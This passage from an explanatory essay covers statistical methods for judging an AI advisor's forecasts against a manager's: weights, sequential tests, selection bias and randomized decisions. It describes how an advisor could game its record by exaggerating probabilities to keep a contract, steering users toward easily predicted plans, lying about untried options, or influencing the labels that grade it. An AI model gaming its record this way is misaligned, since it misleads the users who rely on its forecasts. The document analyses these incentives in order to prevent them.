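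This also explains the two sample sizes for 50% against 80%. About 17 disagreements can show that the weight should be above zero, and about 88 can show that it should be above one half.

A positive weight can also come from the manager's general overconfidence. If releases she gives 80% ship only 65% of the time whatever the advisor says, any advisor that always gave a lower number would earn some weight. She can check this by looking at the releases that both of them gave 80%. If those also shipped 65% of the time, the advisor's dissent added nothing, and she should correct her own forecasts before giving the advisor credit. This check is another reason to record p for every claim.

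**Performance weighting** sets each party's weight from its past scores. In Cooke's classical model, which risk analysts use to combine expert opinions, each expert answers test questions from the field whose correct answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. An expert's weight is the product of a calibration score and a score for how informative the expert's answers are, and experts below a cut-off get no weight. With only an advisor and a user, a cut-off is risky because it can discard a lower-scoring advisor that still has useful information.

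Multiplicative weights, a method from machine learning, starts both parties with a weight of 1. After each outcome, it multiplies each party's weight by e^(−½ × the party's Brier score) and rescales the two weights to add up to 1. (With log scores, and without the ½, this is the odds calculation for ten releases.) The blend's total Brier score is guaranteed to be at most 1.39 worse than the better party's, however long the record and however the outcomes arise. Averaged per disagreement, this limit is loose over ten disagreements but close to zero over a thousand.

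The methods disagree considerably about a short record. For the original ten disagreements of 50% against 80%, they give these weights:

| Method | Five late | Two late |
|---|---|---|
| Odds, assuming one party is right | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Five candidate weights | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Recalibration table with ten imaginary cases at 80% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Regression | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiplicative weights | 0.61 | 0.39 |

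Regression matches the observed frequency, so it is the least suitable method for ten entries. For a log of this size, the five candidate weights are a reasonable default. They use every entry, allow the true probability to lie between the two forecasts, and keep the estimated weight from jumping to zero or one. Once the log has a few hundred entries, the recalibration table can replace them, at least for the common kinds of disagreement.

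### Checking the record as it grows

The figure of 88 assumes that the manager waits for 88 outcomes and checks once. In practice she'll check after each release and be tempted to announce a verdict the first time the difference is significant. Each check is another chance for a false alarm. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated two forecasters of equal skill over 600 outcomes, with a test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time. When the analyst also checked after 150, 300 and 450 outcomes and stopped at the first significant result, the false alarm rate rose to 12%, and with more checks it reached 15%.

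Their solution treats the record as a series of bets. The manager starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that her own forecasts are at least as good as the advisor's. For 50% against 80%, the claim implies that the release has at least a 65% chance of shipping. Before the outcome, she picks a betting probability between that midpoint and the advisor's number. Henzi and Ziegel go halfway in a study of rain forecasts, which here means 57.5%. The outcome then multiplies her money:

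- If the release ships, by 0.575/0.65 = 0.88.
- If it slips, by 0.425/0.35 = 1.21.

The expected multiplier is 1 if the true chance of shipping is 65%, and below 1 if the chance is higher. So if her forecasts are at least as good, her bets are fair at best, and the chance of ever turning one dollar into $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often she checks or when she stops. If the money reaches $20, she can immediately reject the claim at the 5% level.

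Statisticians call the running total an e-value. For the ten disagreements with five late releases it is $1.43, which is very weak evidence.

A test that lets the manager check the record at any time needs a larger sample. If the advisor's 50% is right, the manager needs about 115 disagreements for an 80% chance of reaching $20. A test of the same one-sided claim that looks only once needs about 69. (The figure of 88 is higher than 69 because it allows for a verdict in either direction.) The longer test is the valid one for someone who will look early anyway. In Henzi and Ziegel's own comparison of rain forecasts at four airports, e-values and ordinary tests mostly led to the same conclusions.

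Henzi and Ziegel test the claim that one forecaster is at least as good as the other on every occasion, so reaching $20 shows only that the other was better on some occasions. Choe and Ramdas imagine a forecaster who is slightly better on Sundays and much worse on the other six days. A powerful enough test would eventually reject the claim that this forecaster is never better, though nobody should prefer this forecaster overall.

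Choe and Ramdas test the average difference instead. They also provide a confidence sequence, a 95% interval for that average which the manager can recalculate after every outcome. The chance that the interval ever misses the true average is at most 5%. The interval is more useful than the test for deciding how much to trust an advisor, because it also shows how large the advantage could be.

A manager could also check whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies, using the e-values that Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) built in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends the approach to several forecasters, which would suit her if she has more than two advisors.

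Multiplying the bets is valid only if each outcome is known before the next forecast. Releases overlap, so a disagreement logged in May can still be open when she logs another in June. For forecasts made at regular intervals, Henzi and Ziegel sort them into series in which the waiting periods don't overlap, multiply the bets within each series, and average the results. This keeps the error guarantee but weakens the test further.

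### Outcomes that move together

All these sample sizes treat each disagreement as an independent piece of evidence. Disagreements about four releases that depend on the same delayed component are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. If a log of 88 disagreements consists of 22 such groups, and score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the usual formula divides 88 by 1 + 3 × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 35 independent disagreements.

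Miller measured the effect on tests for language models. One reading test, DROP, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large, so the test provided about a ninth of the information that 9,622 independent questions would. On another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error grew by only 10%. The manager can't know in advance which test her record resembles, but she can apply the same correction by adding up the score differences within each project and treating the project as the unit. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) reports that the correction works from the observed differences and doesn't assume a particular distribution. It does need a fair number of groups, and three or four large projects are too few.

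Collecting five answers from the advisor about one release, or logging a new forecast for it every week, doesn't help either, because the manager still has only one release. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes the clustering correction because treating repeated samples as independent understates the error. The same caution applies to Alur and colleagues' 1,610 questions, which come from 322 prediction markets at five dates each.

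### Thin topics and borrowed records

The manager will also want a weight for each topic, but splitting forty disagreements into eight topics leaves five for each and gives her eight chances to find a pattern that isn't there. If the advisor is no better or worse than she is on any topic, and she runs a 5% test on each, the chance of at least one false discovery is about 34%. The *evalci* library corrects for every comparison a user makes, including the uninteresting ones a report would leave out.

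A compromise is to start each topic at the overall weight and move away only as the topic's own entries accumulate. Suppose the advisor's overall weight is 0.49 and its five disagreements about hiring, taken alone, suggest a weight of 1. If the manager counts the overall record as twenty extra disagreements about hiring, the weight for hiring becomes (5 × 1 + 20 × 0.49)/25, or 0.59. She chooses twenty by judging how much topics differ, and can revise it when several topics have long records.

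The developer of an AI system could solve the shortage of data by pooling disagreements from thousands of users, but the right weight depends on the user as well as the advisor. Suppose half the users who say 80% when the advisor says 50% are experts whose releases ship 80% of the time, and the other half are novices whose releases ship 50% of the time. In the pooled record, 65% of releases ship, which implies a weight of one half for everybody and a forecast that is 15 points wrong for every user. A pooled record, ideally from users with similar experience, is better used as a starting point that is then adjusted using each user's own log.

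Pooled outcomes are also correlated, because users consult the same model and live through the same events. A single mistaken belief about a supplier, for example, could produce thousands of wrong objections in a week. E-values offer some protection because, as Henzi and Ziegel point out, the plain average of several e-values is always a valid e-value, although they can be multiplied only if they are independent or sequential.

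Corrections fitted on other data can still be useful. Alur and colleagues tested ways to sharpen an AI system's overcautious forecasts on 498 questions, where its uncorrected Brier score was 0.1140. A correction fitted on a different set of questions lowered the score to 0.1104, and one fitted on the same kind of questions lowered it to 0.1071. For a user with no record of her own, a correction fitted on other data would be better than none, although it may not suit the cases where she and the AI disagree.

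### When the model changes

A record that takes seven years to build is of little use if the advisor changes every few months. If the manager starts a new log with each version, none will reach 88 entries, but a single log would mix several advisors. Choe and Ramdas's interval remains valid when the difference in skill changes over time, but it then describes the average difference over the whole period. In one of their simulations, a forecaster that had been ahead fell behind after a sudden change. A long average can hide a similar reversal after an update.

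She could discount the old entries. If she counts each disagreement with the previous version as half an entry, the sum of log score differences falls from 2.23 to 1.12, and the new version starts with odds of about 3 to 1 and a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.90. The right discount depends on how similar the versions are.

If she has kept the documents, a better option is to replay the log. She gives the new version the project plan and bug list exactly as they stood on 1 May, asks for a fresh p, and scores it against the q and y already on file. In an afternoon, she could build a record for the new version as long as the old one's. The main danger is that the answer may leak into the replay. A public release date may be in the model's training data, and an internal document may include later edits. Alur and colleagues tested their system on past events and estimated that about 1.65% of its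 search results leaked information from after the forecast date, despite their attempts to block it. Replays are therefore safest for events after the new model's training data ends, or for internal deadlines that nobody published. The replayed scores should also stay in a separate column, because the manager could otherwise try several prompts and keep the one that happens to fit the past.

The replay can also show whether the old record applies to the new version. If both versions give similar probabilities on the old disagreements, she has some reason to give the new one the old weight. If they differ widely, she should go back to a weight near her starting assumption and rely on new outcomes. Either way, she keeps her own forecasts. After a few years she will have enough of them to know how often the things she gives an 80% chance happen, and she can use that to correct q before comparing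 it with the next advisor's p.

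## What can be scored when the rejected advice is never tried?

Every method for setting a weight needs outcomes, and some disagreements never produce one. In the dispute over testing, the advisor put the risk of ten critical bugs at 60% after a two-week test and 25% after a six-week test. The manager put it at 20% and 15%. She will run only one of the two tests, so she will see only that test's result.

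Which forecasts she can score depends on what they are about:

| Forecast about | Example | If she rejects the advice | If she follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event her decision doesn't affect | A rival launches before 1 July | Scored | Scored |
| Her own plan | Ten critical bugs after a two-week test | Scored | Never tested |
| The advisor's plan | Ten critical bugs after a six-week test | Never tested | Scored |

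A bare recommendation such as "test for six weeks" contains no probability to score, whether or not the user follows it. If she follows it and the release goes well, it might have gone just as well after a shorter test.

The claim in the log has to keep the words "if we test for two weeks." If she heeds the warning and tests for longer, there will probably be fewer bugs, and without those words the warning that prevented them would count as a false alarm. Keeping the condition lets her mark the claim as untested instead of scoring it zero.

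### Heeded warnings disappear from the record

Suppose the company has logged 200 warnings about its managers' plans. The advisor gave every plan a 40% chance of failing, and the manager in charge gave it 15% before reading the advice. The advisor's reasons then convinced the managers in 100 cases, and they changed those plans.

| Warnings | Failure rate if the plan goes ahead | What the managers do | Average score difference |
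|---|---|---|---|
| 100 convincing | 60% | Change the plan | +0.16, never recorded |
| 100 unconvincing | 20% | Keep the plan | −0.04 |
| All 200 | 40% | | +0.06 |

The advisor's 40% was right on average and would have beaten the managers over all 200 warnings. But the log contains only the 100 warnings they dismissed, where the advisor's figure was twice the true rate. Because the managers were good at recognising sound warnings, the advisor's record looks worse than it should. If they had chosen which warnings to heed by tossing a coin, the log would still have been missing half the warnings, but it would have been a fair sample.

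Of the 100 dismissed warnings, 20 were followed by failures. If the managers had also dismissed the 100 warnings they heeded, there could have been anywhere from 0 to 100 more. The failure rate over all 200 could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, a range that includes both the managers' 15% and the advisor's 40%. A longer log of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range. Anyone who quotes the average score should at least say what share of the warnings it covers.

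### Can recommendations alone show who knows more?

*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies the harder case in which the parties give no probabilities. Its leading example is a government that makes decisions and an opposition that proposes alternatives nobody tries. In each round, the user picks an option and the advisor names one. An outside observer sees both choices, but only the result of the user's option. One party knows everything the other knows, plus enough more to choose better on average, and the observer has to work out which party that is.

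If both parties simply name the option they think best, the observer may never find out. In Babichenko's example, a safe option always pays 2 and a risky one pays either 3 or 1, so the risky option is better when its chance of paying 3 is above one half. Fifteen typical decisions look like this:

| Decisions | User picks | Advisor names | Result | Chance that risky pays 3, if the advisor knows more | The same chance, if the user knows more |
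|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 2 | 0% | 40% |
| 5 | Safe | Risky | 2 | 80% | 40% |
| 5 | Risky | Risky | 3 four times, 1 once | 80% | 80% |

The parties disagree in the middle row. The risky option would have yielded 2.6 on average if the advisor knows more, so the user should have taken it, but only 1.8 if the user knows more, so she was right to refuse. The observer sees the safe option yield 2 in both cases, so even a million more decisions wouldn't show which of them knows more. This case is probably the closest to an ordinary AI advisor, which recommends a plan because it expects the plan to work.

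### A test for parties who want to win

Surprisingly, the observer can succeed if both parties try to manipulate the result. Babichenko assumes that each party cares only about being selected as the better-informed one, not about how the decisions turn out, and calls this perspective extreme.

A scoring test gives each round a number based on the two choices and the result, then averages the numbers. A positive average selects the user and a negative one selects the advisor. For two options and simultaneous choices, the following test works. The result of the user's option counts in her favour if the advisor named the same option, and against her if the advisor named the other one. An average of zero selects the user. (With n options, a mismatch counts for only 1/(n − 1) of the result, because matching is harder.)

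The user therefore tries to match the advisor, which tries to avoid a match. To protect herself, she has to pick each option with a probability inversely proportional to its expected value. If she knows everything the advisor knows, she can do this and keep the average at zero, which is enough to win. If the advisor knows more, it will sometimes see that her probabilities are wrong and can exploit the mistake.

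This test is bad for the decisions themselves. Suppose everyone knows that option A pays 9 and option B pays 1. The user's scores are:

| | Advisor names A | Advisor names B |
|---|---|---|
| User picks A | +9 | −9 |
| User picks B | −1 | +1 |

She should pick A every time, but then the advisor would name B every time and win. Her safest strategy is to pick A one time in ten, because 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1 and the advisor then gains nothing from naming either option. With this strategy, her decisions yield 1.8 on average instead of 9.

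Babichenko proves that other scoring tests can't avoid this kind of loss. With two options and simultaneous choices, no test that identifies the better-informed party can guarantee the user more than half of what they could have earned by choosing only for the best result, and choosing at random already guarantees that much.

The proof uses a safe option and a long shot. Suppose the safe option yields 100 and the long shot yields either 1,000,000 or 1. The user should take the long shot if it has a 1% chance of success, because its expected value is then about 10,000, and refuse it if it has no chance. But that one-percentage-point difference barely changes the expected scores, so a test can't make her take the long shot much more often when it has a 1% chance than when it has none. If she takes it half the time in both cases, she gets about half of the attainable value in each, and a test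 that improves her result in one case worsens it in the other.

An observer can get around the limit by testing rarely. Babichenko suggests scoring only rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and giving the user a small reward for good results in all the others. In the long run, this identifies the better-informed party with a probability as close to 1 as the observer likes, and makes the decisions almost no worse. But only ten of the first 100 decisions would count towards the test. If the number of rounds is fixed, the proof needs at least 16/δ⁴ of them to guarantee that a better-informed advisor will probably win, where δ is the advisor's edge per round. That is 160,000 rounds for an edge of 0.1. Fewer may be enough in practice, but a product manager will not make nearly that many decisions.

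### When one party speaks first

Simultaneous choices suit a contest better than advice, because a user who must decide before hearing the advice can't use it. Babichenko proves that if one party sees the other's choice first, no scoring test can in general identify the better-informed party, even with two options and a problem that never changes. The score can use the result of only one option, but which option is better depends on the value of both.

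There is an exception when one option is safe, the other is risky, and the advisor speaks first. Imagine a series of projects that the user can accept or reject. Rejecting always pays 2, and accepting pays 3 or 1. The user's scores are:

| | Project pays 3 | Project pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor said reject, user accepts | +1 | −1 |
| Advisor said accept, user accepts | −1 | +1 |
| User rejects | 0 | 0 |

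The advisor is now selected if the average score is zero. If the advisor knows more, it can recommend the better option every time, and the user can't expect a positive score. If the user knows more, she can win by accepting a project only when she sees that the advisor is wrong about it. But to win this way, she has to accept bad projects to expose the advisor's mistakes and reject good ones that it correctly recommended.

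The exception does not apply if the user speaks first. The advisor may be correct that she should not have rejected a project, but there will be no result to confirm it.

All these results apply to tests that use only choices and outcomes. Babichenko avoids them by asking both parties to forecast what will happen under the option the user takes, then selecting the party with the smaller average squared error. For a yes/no outcome, this comparison of errors is the log's score difference. An advisor that doesn't yet know the user's decision can give a forecast for each option, as the manager's advisor did for the short and long tests.

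The manager therefore gets a scored pair of forecasts whichever test she runs, but the pair from the short test is more useful. She and the advisor are 40 points apart on the short test and only 10 points apart on the long one. If the advisor's figures are right, the sample-size formula shows that it would take about 47 dismissed warnings of this kind, or about 590 heeded ones, to establish that the advisor forecasts better than she does.

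Forecasts don't remove the selection problem either. Babichenko's solution works because one party knows everything the other knows. But in the log of 200 warnings, the managers used what they learned from the advisor's reasons to decide which plans to test, and neither recorded forecast included that knowledge.

### When advice decides which forecast counts

Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, discuss a broadcaster that can air only one of two shows and asks how likely each is to attract ten million viewers. A forecaster loses nothing by being wrong about the show that never airs. Chen and Kash build on work by Othman and Sandholm, who showed in 2010 that no scoring rule makes full honesty the only best strategy if the decision-maker follows a fixed rule, such as always choosing the option with the best forecast.

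Ordinary scoring can also reward bad advice. Suppose plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B has a 5% chance. An honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.24 if the user chooses A and 0.05 if she chooses B. An advisor optimized for the lowest score would steer her towards B, because its failure is easy to predict.

Othman and Sandholm fix this by giving the advisor a point if the plan works and subtracting its Brier score whether or not it works. Damani and colleagues later used the same formula as a training reward. Under this rule, an honest forecast earns an average of 0.36 for plan A and 0.0025 for plan B, so the advisor does best by recommending the better plan and forecasting its chance of success honestly. But the score also depends on how good the available plans were, so a manager can't use it to compare advisors that worked on different projects.

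Comparing the advisor with the user brings the bad incentive back. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but gives solar only 1/3. If the expert says so, the company switches to wind, where there is nothing to correct, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company stays with solar. The expert then expects to gain 1/9 in the log's Brier units for being right about solar. (The paper's scale doubles this to 2/9.)

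The expert profits from a correct warning only if the company doesn't act on it. The expert isn't penalised for lying about wind because forecasts about options nobody takes are void, as *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* explains. A user who selects advisors by their score differences may therefore end up favouring advisors whose best warnings fail to persuade her.

### Following the advisor at random

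Choosing partly at random can restore the incentive to give honest advice. Chen and colleagues prove that, when experts are scored on how much they improve an earlier forecast, honesty is always the best strategy only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The decision-maker then divides each score by the probability she gave the chosen option. They compare her to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If the assistant might grade any question, and gives more weight to the ones she rarely picks, a student's expected mark is the same as if she had graded everything.

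In the energy example, the expert's expected total becomes the sum of the scores for solar and wind. The total is +0.11 if the expert is honest, and making the false claim about wind lowers it by 0.16, to −0.05.

Choosing between options at random keeps forecasters honest only if the scoring rule is also right. Chen and Kash describe a market that correctly estimates two options' chances of success at 80% and 70%, and a decision-maker who picks one at random with probabilities proportional to those estimates. Under a scoring rule that would keep a lone expert honest, a trader who agrees with both estimates still expects to profit by changing them both to 75%. The decision-maker could then no longer tell which option is better.

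Random choices also correct the selection problem, which exists even if the advisor's score has no influence on its advice. Suppose the managers draw a random number for each of the 200 warnings and do the opposite of what they intended in 10% of cases. They would go ahead with about 90 of the 100 plans whose warnings they found unconvincing and about 10 of the 100 whose warnings convinced them.

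| Warnings | Plans that go ahead | Failures | Chance of going ahead | Weight per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconvincing | 90 | 18 | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| Convincing | 10 | 6 | 0.1 | 10 |

The raw failure rate is 24%. Weighting each plan by one divided by its chance of going ahead gives (18 × 1.11 + 6 × 10)/200, or 40%, which is the correct rate for all 200 plans. The same weights change the average score difference from −0.02 to +0.06.

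This method, called inverse propensity weighting, has a cost in precision because ten plans now carry half of the total weight. A common measure of that cost is the effective sample size, which *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks* (2018) describes as the number of unweighted observations that would give the same variance:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 200² / 1,111 = 36

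The 100 tested plans have an effective sample size of only 36. If the managers overrode themselves 1% of the time, they would test about 99 plans with unconvincing warnings and one with a convincing warning, and the effective sample size would be only four. The whole correction would depend on how the plan with the convincing warning turned out. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) uses a rule of thumb from the statistician Art Owen to reject an estimate if the effective sample size is below 1% of the actual one. Four out of 100 would pass, so the managers should probably set a stricter limit.

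Testing the advisor's own plans is just as slow. Suppose a manager who would normally reject all of them instead follows one in ten, chosen at random. Collecting the 88 results needed for a typical 50%-against-80% disagreement would then take about 880 disputes, or 73 years at a dozen disputes a year.

The managers also have to go ahead with ten plans despite warnings that convinced them, and about six of those will fail. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a decision-maker's promise to do this may not be credible. For someone who wants a good recommendation but doesn't need a record, they suggest instead giving a single expert a share of the profit and always following that expert's advice.

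Random choices make more sense when there are many decisions and a mistake does little harm. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) uses effective sample size to check data from this sort of system. A manager could choose randomly when wording routine emails or placing small orders with interchangeable suppliers. She should write down the probability before she draws the number, because she can't reliably reconstruct the weights afterwards. The record would then cover emails and small orders, and she would have to judge how well it applies to decisions such as the length of a test.

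### Evidence she can still collect

The plan the manager adopts sometimes shows how the one she abandoned would have gone. Suppose she heeds the warning and tests for six weeks instead of two. Any critical bug that testers first find in weeks three to six would probably have reached customers after a two-week test. Before she decides, she and the advisor can forecast whether weeks three to six of testing would turn up at least ten critical bugs. They can score the forecasts if she runs the six-week test.

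This is an intermediate outcome, or proxy. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes using forecasts of proxies in place of random decisions. A proxy can mislead, since testers may find obscure bugs that no customer would have noticed within 30 days. The manager can check for this in past releases by comparing the bugs testers found late with those customers reported. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) lists other substitutes for a missing outcome, including audits, milestones and reports from other advisors. It adds the condition that an advisor must not influence the answer key used to grade it.

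Comparable cases are easier to find but also easier to dispute. Suppose the company has shipped 20 earlier releases after a short test, and five of them had at least ten critical bugs. That 25% rate supports the manager's 20%. But only two of the 16 simple releases had that many bugs, compared with three of the four complex ones. If version 4.0 is complex, the 75% rate supports the advisor's 60%, although four releases are very little evidence. Babichenko leaves comparisons with other countries or earlier periods out of the model because people can rarely agree on which case is most similar. The manager and the advisor should choose the comparison group before either looks at the results. Even then, the manager should keep the result apart from the scored entries, because it is an estimate of what would have happened.

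When a user rejects the advice, the advisor's forecasts can still be scored if her decision affects neither the outcome nor whether anyone learns it. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) notes that the usual analysis of scoring rules assumes forecasters have no influence over whether anyone learns the outcome. A forecast of whether a borrower will repay breaks this assumption, because a lender who turns the borrower down never finds out. A forecast of next year's unemployment rate satisfies it, because the figure is published whether or not the lender makes the loan.

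Many warnings contain a claim of this kind. When the manager asks why the short test is risky, the advisor might answer that an outside payment company will probably change its software in June, which would break part of version 4.0. She can log the claim "the payment company releases a new version by 30 June", along with the advisor's probability of 70% and her own of 20%. She can then score it no matter how long she tests.

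The advisor could be right about the payment company and still wrong about the bugs. To check its bug forecasts, she can compare them with what customers reported for the releases that did go ahead after a payment change.

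## Can an advisor earn a good record without better judgement?

An advisor can earn a good record without better judgement if the record measures only calibration. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can stay calibrated in the long run whatever the weather does. The forecaster has to choose some forecasts at random, because otherwise an opponent who knew the method could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry the rest of the time.

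In an invented example of the trick, an advisor forecasts only in multiples of 10% and looks only at its own log. It has given ten releases a 60% chance, and seven shipped, one more than forecast. It has given ten others a 70% chance, and six shipped, one fewer than forecast. The miscounts add up to two releases. For the next release, the advisor tosses a coin to choose between 60% and 70%. The table gives the new total.

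| | Coin picks 60% | Coin picks 70% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release ships | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.05 |
| Release slips | 1.4 | 2.7 | 2.05 |

The average is the same in both rows, so an opponent who can't predict the coin can't choose an outcome that spoils the record. The total grows by only 0.05, and it would grow by less on a finer scale. The advisor can always find a suitable pair of neighbouring forecasts, because 0% is never too high and 100% is never too low.

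Foster and Vohra (2011) prove the general result in their survey *Calibration* by treating forecasting as a game. If the opponent had to announce the odds of each outcome, the forecaster could quote those odds and be calibrated. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, implies that a forecaster who may randomise can do just as well without the announcement.

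Checking subgroups is of limited help. Suppose releases alternate between two late and two punctual. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated overall, on odd-numbered releases and on even-numbered ones. Checking just the releases that follow two late ones would reveal the pattern, because those are always punctual. But the survey reports that for any list of such checks that a computer could run, some forecasting method eventually passes them all without any knowledge of the subject.

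### Tests of a single forecaster

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extended the result beyond calibration. If a test gives a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts, and a forecaster who states the true probabilities passes it at least 90% of the time, then an ignorant forecaster can also pass it at least 90% of the time, whatever the outcomes.

Suppose there is only one release and the advisor says 50%. If that is the true probability, a test that failed the forecast after one of the two results would reject a correct forecast half the time. The test therefore has to pass a forecast of 50% after both results, so the ignorant advisor can pass by saying 50%.

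With ten releases, a stricter test can fail an advisor that says 50% every time if all ten ship, which has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening when 50% is right. To pass, the ignorant advisor then has to choose at random among several sets of forecasts, and the game argument proves that a suitable way to randomize exists. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, because a random choice among good tests is itself a good test. Shmaya extended the result to an even wider class of tests. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, note that some tests do defeat ignorant forecasters, but these need extra predictions conditional on other events.

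A pass mark is hard to set because the tester doesn't know how predictable the releases are. An average Brier score of 0.25 is poor if a good forecaster could tell which releases will slip. If every release is a coin toss, 0.25 is the best possible score, and an honest forecaster would fail a test that required 0.20 or lower.

### Why a second forecaster helps

Suppose a coin toss before each release sets its chance of shipping at either 90% or 10%. One forecaster knows the result of the toss and the other always says 50%. Both are calibrated, but the informed forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.09 and the other has 0.25. After ten releases, the informed forecaster's total log score is better by 3.7 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 40 to 1.

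Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, proved that a simple test based on reputation can identify which of two experts is informed, to any desired precision, within a fixed time. If a coin toss sets the chance of an event at either 90% or 10%, a forecaster who doesn't know the result can say 50%. A tester with no other forecaster to compare can't object, because the overall chance is 50%. A rival who knows the result shows that a better forecast was available.

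If a single coin toss sets the chance for every release, the ignorant forecaster can learn that chance and soon be almost as good as the informed one. It forecasts 50% at first, 82% after one punctual release and 89% after two. *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) describes this as the only alternative in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's result, which is that either the test finds the informed expert or the two experts' forecasts are close.

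Kavaler and Smorodinsky ask for a test that treats both experts alike, never picks the wrong one when the other states the true probabilities, and gives each a chance of winning if events occur that the rival called impossible. They prove that essentially one test qualifies. It uses the likelihood ratio, which the manager can get from her log by adding up the differences between the experts' logarithmic scores. The test must be inconclusive in some cases, and it requires an endless record, so she can't use it to decide when to stop.

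Feinberg and Stewart (2008) check each forecaster's calibration separately for each combination of forecasts, much like a recalibration table for p and q. An expert who knows the true probabilities always passes, while a false expert fails except in a mathematically small set of situations.

So an ignorant advisor can't keep beating a user who knows the true odds. But the manager doesn't know them, and she is overconfident, so an advisor can beat her just by always quoting the company's past on-time rate. She should therefore log that rate as a third forecast. If the advisor beats her but not the rate, she has no evidence that it understands her releases.

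### When only the winner counts

Babichenko notes that comparing forecasts usually encourages accurate reports, but a prize for first place can encourage exaggeration instead. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and a rival reports 90%. If the first forecaster reports 80%, it wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it considers 20% likely. If it reports 95%, it wins if the event happens, which it considers 80% likely. Reporting 95% instead of 80% worsens its expected Brier score by 0.0225 but quadruples its chance of winning the prize.

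According to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, the winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games said he had modelled the other entries as well as the games. He then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

A manager creates the same incentive if she renews her advisor's contract only when its total score difference is above zero. Suppose the total is −0.30 with one release left. She gives the release an 80% chance of being on time, and the advisor believes the chance is 75%. If the advisor reports 75%, it gains at most 0.08 and loses the contract. If it reports 50%, a late release, which it believes has a 25% chance, earns it +0.39 and a renewal. But reporting 50% lowers its expected score difference on the release from slightly above zero to −0.06. The manager can avoid creating this incentive by gradually adjusting the weight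 she gives the advisor instead of setting a cut-off.

Ranking can favour exaggeration even when no advisor is trying to win the contract. Suppose 100 advisors guess the results of ten releases at random, always with complete certainty, and each result is as unpredictable as a coin toss. About five of them will get at least eight right and beat an honest advisor that says 50% each time. A company that keeps the top scorer will probably keep one of these five.

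No rule that picks a single winner without using chance can make honesty strictly the best strategy in every case. Such a rule has only a few possible verdicts, while a forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so some changes to a report make no difference. The known remedy is a lottery whose odds depend on the scores. For two forecasters and one event, the chance of winning is

½ + ½ × (rival's Brier score − own Brier score)

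In the 80% case, forecasters who report honestly now have a 50.5% chance of winning, by their own estimate, compared with 49.4% if they report 95%. With many events, the organiser can hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly if they consider the events unrelated, and the most accurate forecaster will almost certainly win if there are enough independent events.

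The lotteries add a lot of noise. Suppose one advisor correctly says 50% each time and its rival says 80%. A manager who chose the advisor with the better total score would need about 20 releases for a 90% chance of picking the right one, but would need about 200 with the lotteries. A manager who pays advisors in proportion to their scores, or uses the scores to set weights, doesn't need a lottery.

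### Who chooses and settles the claims?

Those contest rules assume that everyone forecasts every event. A log may contain only the disagreements that somebody chose to enter, and that selection can make the advisor look more accurate than the user when it isn't.

If the advisor says 50% and the manager says 80% for a set of releases, and 65% of them ship, neither side scores better on average. If someone then voids one in five of the advisor's losses as ambiguous, its average score difference rises from zero to +0.03, which is what it would get with no voiding if the true rate were 60%. If the manager instead forgets to log one in five of her own losses, the average falls to −0.03, in her favour.

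Easy claims can also pad a record. Adding 150 near-certainties to 50 coin tosses improves an advisor's average Brier score from 0.25 to about 0.07. Using the score difference between the advisor and the manager mostly removes this advantage, but people round their probabilities. If the manager types 90% for claims that are 99% certain, an advisor that gives 99% gains about 0.008 per claim on average. A hundred such claims would add as much to its score as nine disagreements in which it correctly gave 50% and the manager gave 80%.

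The manager can prevent most of this by choosing a rule before the outcomes are known, such as "log every release and every hire", and following it even when she and the advisor agree. If there are too many cases, she can log a random sample. Anyone who shares the record should report how many entries are void, and why.

Vague claims let people bias the result after the fact. Suppose one in ten on-time releases lacks a minor feature, and the person who records y counts it as late. In the 65% example, that alone gives the advisor an average of +0.04. The person who decides doubtful cases should therefore see the claim and the evidence but not the two forecasts.

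### Keeping the advisor away from the answer key

The problem is worse if the advisor helps to settle the claims. A user might ask the same AI system to recommend a plan, summarise what happened and decide whether its forecast came true. Della Penna proposes settlement factorization to keep these tasks apart. Advice may influence the decision, but once the decision is fixed, the advisor's report must not influence the label (y in the log) used to grade the advisor.

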